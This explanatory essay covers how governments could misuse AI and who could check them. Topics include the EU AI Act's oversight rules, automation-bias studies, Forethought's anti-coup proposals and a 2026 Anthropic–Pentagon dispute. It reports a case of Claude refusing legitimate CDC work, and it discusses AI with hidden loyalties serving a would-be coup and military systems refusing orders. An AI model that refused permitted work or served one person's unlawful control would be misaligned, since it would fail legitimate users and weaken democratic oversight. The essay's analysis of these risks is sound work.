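A government that misuses AI often controls the officials who would have to investigate it. It appoints most supervisors, can lawfully use force and can keep its systems secret. A chief executive can dismiss a safety researcher who raises concerns, but cannot arrest her or classify her evidence. Government bodies that examine AI companies are a weak check on the state, because the same leader may direct both those bodies and the state's AI.

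### Fewer people who could refuse

Officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and sometimes they must. Under American military law, soldiers may presume that an order is lawful, but this presumption does not protect someone who obeys an order to commit an obvious crime. AI with singular loyalty would carry out even an obviously criminal order.

Suppose an unlawful programme needs 100 officials, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the programme needs only five officials, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Real officials influence each other, and whole bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders, so the real chance that all 100 would go along is higher than 0.6 per cent. Even so, replacing officials with AI removes people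 who might refuse or expose the programme.

Forethought describes how this could happen in a civilian government. A popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch, and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Journalists protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts give in to pressure and allow it. Loyal systems could then help him carry out surveillance, censor people and target opponents, even if the army had no robots. The resignations would help him, because he would have fewer people to dismiss.

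AI could also refuse orders more reliably than people do, since it has no pension or family to protect. Whether it does depends on who writes and checks its rules.

### Officials who could check a government's AI

The table lists the kinds of official who could examine a government's AI and their usual powers, which vary by country. The inspectors general and agency AI officers are American posts, and the data protection authorities are European.

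| Post | What it can see | What it can stop | How a leader can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer of one system | The system's recommendations and some of the evidence behind them | Single decisions, and sometimes the whole system | Reassign the overseer or leave no time for review |
| Agency AI officer | The agency's list of AI systems, tests and impact assessments | Systems that break the agency's rules | Appoint an ally, or classify the system as a matter of national security |
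| Inspector general | The agency's records and staff | Nothing directly; can report abuses and refer crimes to prosecutors | Dismiss the inspector or block a sensitive inquiry |
| Court | Evidence from the parties, including some secret evidence | Unlawful uses | Keep the programme secret so that nobody can sue |
| Legislative committee | Documents and witnesses it can compel; classified briefings | Funding, if the legislature agrees | Rely on loyal members, or brief the committee late |
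| Data protection authority | Personal data, records and premises | Unlawful use of personal data | Claim the national security exemption or cut the authority's budget |

Agency AI officers see ordinary government AI systems most closely. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required each large federal agency to name a chief AI officer. Agencies also had to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, and train the people who oversaw it. But the officer could waive these safeguards in writing, and the memorandum did not cover national security systems.

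Inspectors general are more independent of the agencies they examine, though not of the president, who can remove them if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also stop his department's inspector general from pursuing some inquiries that involve secret plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then inform Congress.

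In the same month, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes. This left the board without a quorum.

Judges are much harder to dismiss, but they can act only when someone brings a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the journalists, lawyers and activists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone marked as a threat by a secret AI system would face the same difficulty.

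Most of these officials could ask who can instruct a government's AI and change its rules. But they usually deal with waste, privacy or the legality of particular decisions, so they would ask only if they chose to or the law required it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set out what a human overseer of a "high-risk" AI system needs. These systems include many that authorities use in policing, border control, the courts and public benefits.

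Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. If a system identifies people at a distance, by their faces for example, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where it would be disproportionate.

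Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and must support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

An overseer with all these powers could still miss an abuse of power. Suppose the police use face recognition to identify people at a peaceful protest. The overseer can reject a false match, but a correct match gives her no reason to intervene, even if the interior minister wants the names so he can harass his critics. Her job is to check the system's output, and somebody else would have to examine the minister's purpose.

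These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a robot army. It would cover a police force that used a military system for ordinary policing. In the United States, a 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review most new designs, although the deputy secretary could waive the review in urgent cases.

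### Whether human overseers catch errors

People often fail to correct a machine even when the evidence is available. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the system had missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking. They made errors about 55 per cent of the time when they could have found the correct information.

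*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

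Experience helps people avoid being misled by wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80 per cent of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right in 82 per cent and 46 per cent of cases, respectively.

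If government officials performed like these radiologists, they would let many errors through. If a system made 1,000 recommendations about benefit claims and 20 were wrong, the least experienced officials would correct about four of the errors and the most experienced about nine.

Officials may not trust machines more than they trust other advisers, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities used to look for benefit fraud, which may have made civil servants more careful. Another possible explanation is that people defer to any adviser who seems competent. An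 agency could counter such deference by having its overseers record their own view of a case before they see the AI's.

Overseers can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But the result fits the World Economic Forum article's argument that better AI can weaken oversight because the human gets less practice. The article recommends that overseers regularly do the work without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

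These experiments all concern honest mistakes. None tested whether an official would stop a system that was working correctly but being used for an unlawful purpose, while her superior waited for the result.

### When a human check becomes a formality

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between control and oversight of an AI system. Control restricts what the system can do, either through limits set in advance or through a person who can intervene as it runs. Oversight mostly works at the level of policy or after the event, by finding failures and getting someone to correct them. An overseer can therefore prevent harm only if she, or someone she can reach in time, also has control.

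Some organisations include a person in an automated process only as a formality, which can happen because the person does not understand the system. A second reviewer may notice what the first missed through tiredness, but Manheim and Homewood point out that further review does not help if the reviewers do not know enough to recognise the failure.

Perhaps more often, the person has too little time. An official who must approve 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If she approves nearly all of them, an inspector cannot tell from her approval rate alone whether the system is excellent or she has stopped reading. The inspector could find out by planting 100 false recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on the false ones. If the official approved 90 of these, her review would be catching only a tenth of the errors.

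An official who has to justify every override of an AI system in writing, but can approve its recommendations with one click, will probably approve more than she should. The agency could also ask for written reasons in a random sample of approvals, and the inspector could check whether officials who often override the system lose promotions.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already addresses part of this problem by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Regulators say that a token human review does not exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A court could therefore examine what the reviewer did, which is harder to fake than a signature on the decision.

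### Forethought's proposals for governments

Forethought wants governments to settle in advance what counts as legitimate use of their AI. One of its principles is that government AI should not serve partisan interests. An overseer could test this by giving a tax agency's system records that are identical except for which party the taxpayer donated to, then comparing how often it selects each party's donors for audit. Governments should also require AI developers to adopt safeguards against coups, either by law or as a condition of buying their products. They need technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive, so that legislators do not have to rely on the president's account of his own systems.

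For the armed forces, Forethought recommends buying AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's robots, a loyalty hidden in one company's models would affect only a quarter of them. But that quarter could still be enough if the rest did nothing, as Davidson warned. The remaining systems would therefore need permission to protect the legislature and the courts, and someone other than the plotter would need to be able to order them to do so.

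A government might also build its most advanced AI in a single central project. Forethought would avoid this unless centralisation was necessary to reduce other risks, in which case it would design the project from the start to resist a coup.

In the armed forces, Forethought's rule that AI should follow the law would require systems to refuse some orders. Commanders have good reason to worry about this. If military systems received 100,000 lawful orders a year and wrongly refused one in 1,000, they would refuse 100 lawful orders, some perhaps in battle. Designers could reduce the danger by limiting refusals to plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote. Doubtful orders could go to a military lawyer outside the commander's direct control. Commanders should also be able to test beforehand which orders the system will refuse.

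Secrecy is a problem because every additional supplier or inspector could leak military plans. Governments could publish the rules on whose orders the AI follows without revealing how a weapon works, since an enemy would gain little from learning that a robot will not attack its own country's parliament. Inspectors would still need security clearance to check that the weapon follows the rules, and the executive usually decides who gets it.

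Manheim and Homewood note that some automated systems act too fast for a person to intervene, and a missile defence system may have only seconds to respond. In such cases, a commander can set limits in advance on where the system operates, for how long and against what kinds of target, and inspectors can review the logs later. An order to use force against people within the country is rarely so urgent, so it could wait for a second authority to confirm it, even if the same system could shoot down a missile without confirmation.

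### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government publicly disputed limits of this kind. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

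At first the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

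Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside their defence work. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

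Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once it was in use on military systems.

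The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon a month later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence later versions. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

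Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two rulings can coexist because the courts interpreted different laws. The table compares them.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Judge Rita Lin | US Court of Appeals, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
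| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
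| Effect | The wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work |

The appeals court relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Staff there were using the standard commercial model, which declined some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The case shows that a supplier's training can block legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about a model built for national security users.

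The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

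### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company makes an exception for fully autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough, and using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It makes another for mass domestic surveillance because such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent that surveillance. Anthropic accepts that operational decisions belong to the military and says its exceptions concern only broad kinds of use.

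The Pentagon objects to any private company having a veto over its operations. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which would be a serious handicap in combat. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The appeals court took a similar view. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a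 Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Concern about accountability does not justify punishing a supplier for refusing a demand. The concern is a good one, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something more legitimate. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. A president who wanted AI that obeyed him personally could put the same pressure on a company that refused to build it.

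A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard by itself. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, protects the state against hidden loyalties in one company's product, but it also lets the state replace a company that objects. Only a rule that applied to every supplier would prevent the state from avoiding an objection by switching suppliers.

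Congress could write such a rule, either prohibiting particular uses of AI or requiring the Pentagon to show that a weapon meets a set standard of reliability. This would answer the objection that companies are unelected, and the limits would not depend on one contract. Legislators might choose weaker limits than Anthropic's, or none, but they would have to vote on them in public.

Someone would still have to check that the armed forces obeyed the law. Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The Pentagon's inspector general could use the scores to decide which prompts to read, and could then look for domestic surveillance without showing Anthropic any military secrets. The defence secretary might stop the inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress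 would then find out.
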